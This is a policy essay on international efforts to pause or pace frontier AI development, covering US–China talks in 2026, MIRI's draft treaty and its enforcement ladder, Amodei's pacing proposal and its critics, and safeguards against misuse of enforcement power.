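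The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They widened their contacts in 2026 but have not agreed to limit development. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

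Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is hard to confirm because the White House had not published its account of the meeting when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* described it.

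Shared testing methods could help the two countries agree on a capability threshold, and an incident channel could shorten the time they need to decide what to do after a breach. But neither requires a country to stop training or admit inspectors.

Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that stifled the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He wants to preserve America's lead, and a treaty that froze development would at least prevent the country from extending it.

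China's public statements are more favorable to international rules. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites. In July he called for open-source AI and wider access for developing countries. A pause could conflict with both aims, since inspectors can't control published model weights and the MIRI draft would deny chips to countries that didn't join.

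Export controls make a deal harder to reach. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. American officials see the controls as a source of leverage and extra time. An offer to freeze AI development while the controls stay in place could look to Beijing like a plan to make China's disadvantage permanent.

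### How the MIRI draft would treat violators and outsiders

According to MIRI's explanation of the draft treaty, enforcement starts with incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that don't join would lose access to advanced chips and the machines for making them, and members could ban imports of their AI services.

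The draft would also ban member countries' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping forbidden research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. Former AI developers could get funded jobs in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for a secret project to hire.

If a country were credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, the response would escalate:

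1. Members impose sanctions.
2. They use cyber operations to disrupt the project.
3. They seize or disable its hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it.

Later measures depend less on persuading the violator. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept years of sanctions, so the draft would also let members sabotage the project. In the formula, sanctions raise *F* and sabotage lowers *G*.

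MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. It has kept building nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions from most of the world, which shows that a poor country can bear heavy penalties if it wants a weapon badly enough. Sabotage delayed Iran's programme, which is more encouraging, but Iran's centrifuges were at known sites and a hidden data centre may be hard to find.

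These measures are most plausible against smaller countries. The United States and China would lead the treaty's Executive Council, and nobody could safely seize a data centre belonging to either. If one broke the pause, the other could resume training, threaten to expand its nuclear arsenal or cut off trade. These threats might work because both countries have a lot to lose, but enforcement between them would then depend on a balance of power rather than the treaty's procedures.

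Scher uses past arms-control treaties to argue that a halt isn't absurd, but he doesn't claim it would be easy. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI and sell it for many useful purposes. The Montreal Protocol did restrict a commercial product, CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, but he puts that market at about $10 billion. Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. Annual sales and share values aren't directly comparable, but the industry resisting an AI treaty would be much larger.

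### Should development stop, slow down or change direction?

Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. Anthropic expands on the argument about authoritarian states in its scenarios for 2028, where it says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should take care not to squander it.

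His first reason is strong against a pause by the United States alone but weaker against a verified pause that includes China, because neither country would then be building AI first. To oppose that kind of pause, he would have to argue that verification would fail or that the lost benefits would outweigh the reduction in risk. The evidence on hidden chips partly supports the claim that verification would fail. MIRI's researchers reply that avoiding the lost benefits can't justify even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that a US–China coalition could enforce a halt if leaders took that risk seriously. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

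Amodei (2026) accepts the case for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He would let training continue during that time but limit how fast capabilities advance.

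Olle Häggström thinks the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes is far too little. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, singles out Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help build the next. If only six more generations separated today's models from dangerous ones, as he optimistically supposes, those waits would add 84 days in total. The 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add about a year and a half, roughly as much time as he says researchers need.

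The Institute for Progress proposes a different response to crossing a threshold. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what level. Once a company passed that level, it would have incentives to move chips and staff into making existing AI more widely available, or into research that makes further automation safer. The institute says AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

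Compliance costs a company less if it can redirect its resources to permitted work. Suppose 30,000 of Kestrel's chips would earn $6 billion through forbidden research. Kestrel would gain $6 billion by breaking the rule if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but only $2 billion if it could earn $4 billion by using them to serve customers. A third of the original fine would then deter it equally well. But Kestrel could describe capability research as safety research, so the regulator would need the same close access to its records that a selective pause requires. And if the work were dangerous enough, an incentive to do less of it would be too weak.

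The institute isn't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless, including better verification technology. They also want the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare guidelines and ways of checking them. MIRI's plan also begins with transparency and trust-building. People who disagree about a pause could therefore support much of the same work for the next few years.

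### Who restrains the enforcer?

An authority strong enough to stop AI development could misuse its power. It could halt one company's training run to help another, spy on researchers for political reasons, or let its own military continue work that it forbids elsewhere. Brivael Le Pogam criticised Amodei for neglecting this danger, and also warns that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape regulation and shut out newcomers. One of the Institute for Progress's five tests for any policy is whether it would create a regulatory body that officials or companies are likely to misuse.

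Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty's central registers of chips and its tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would see the treaty as a definite increase in state power to guard against a danger that may never arise.

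They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about decisions. A national law could go further by having one body measure capabilities, another issue orders, and a court hear appeals quickly. The authority would publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed. Commerce published no such explanation when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable. These safeguards take time, so an emergency order would have to come before the review.

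Dividing power between countries is less effective if only two of them govern the treaty. The United States and China could use their positions on the Executive Council to decide which other countries get chips and for what purpose. Scher and colleagues expect the council to include other powerful states, but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Countries left off the council would have less reason to trust it, and the treaty needs nearly all of them to join.

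### What makes a pause last, and who may end it

The Iran nuclear deal shows that good inspection isn't enough to preserve an agreement. The United States left in May 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year, and the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb eventually fell to a few weeks. Any AI treaty would face similar risks from elections, changes of leadership and unrelated disputes.

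To make leaving harder, the MIRI draft requires a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and other members may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. The 12-month requirement would restrain a government that was leaving over costs or politics. But a country that left in order to race would want to keep its chips. It could ignore the requirement and might need only weeks to train its model.

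A pause is more likely to last if its members keep gaining from it. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because manufacturers could profit from the substitutes they developed for CFCs. Companies that earn most of their income from permitted uses of existing models might similarly tolerate a halt in training, or even defend it against newcomers. That would help enforcement, but those companies might also oppose ending the pause when it was safe to end it.

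A longer pause would also be harder to maintain. If better training methods kept cutting compute needs threefold a year, those needs would fall about 59,000-fold over a ten-year pause. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so they consider a ban on research indispensable, though they dislike it.

One proposal would end the halt when researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts broadly agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. It also suggests a single, globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These goals are reasonable, but few are measurable. Negotiators would have to decide in advance how many experts must agree, or one country could always claim that the conditions hadn't been met.

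How the treaty handles disagreement between the United States and China could determine how the pause ends. If the pause continued until both agreed to lift it, either could prolong it for its own advantage, perhaps while catching up in chips. If it lapsed unless both renewed it, either could end it by refusing to sign. Continuing by default is safer when the main fear is catastrophe, but countries would be more willing to join if the treaty required a new decision after, say, five years.

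A shorter limit makes sense for an order against a single company. The order could lapse after 90 days unless an independent panel renewed it, so that officials couldn't punish the company indefinitely by doing nothing. The company might then try to wait out the 90 days without fixing the problem. A legislature could prevent this by starting the 90 days only once the company had given evaluators the access and evidence they asked for.
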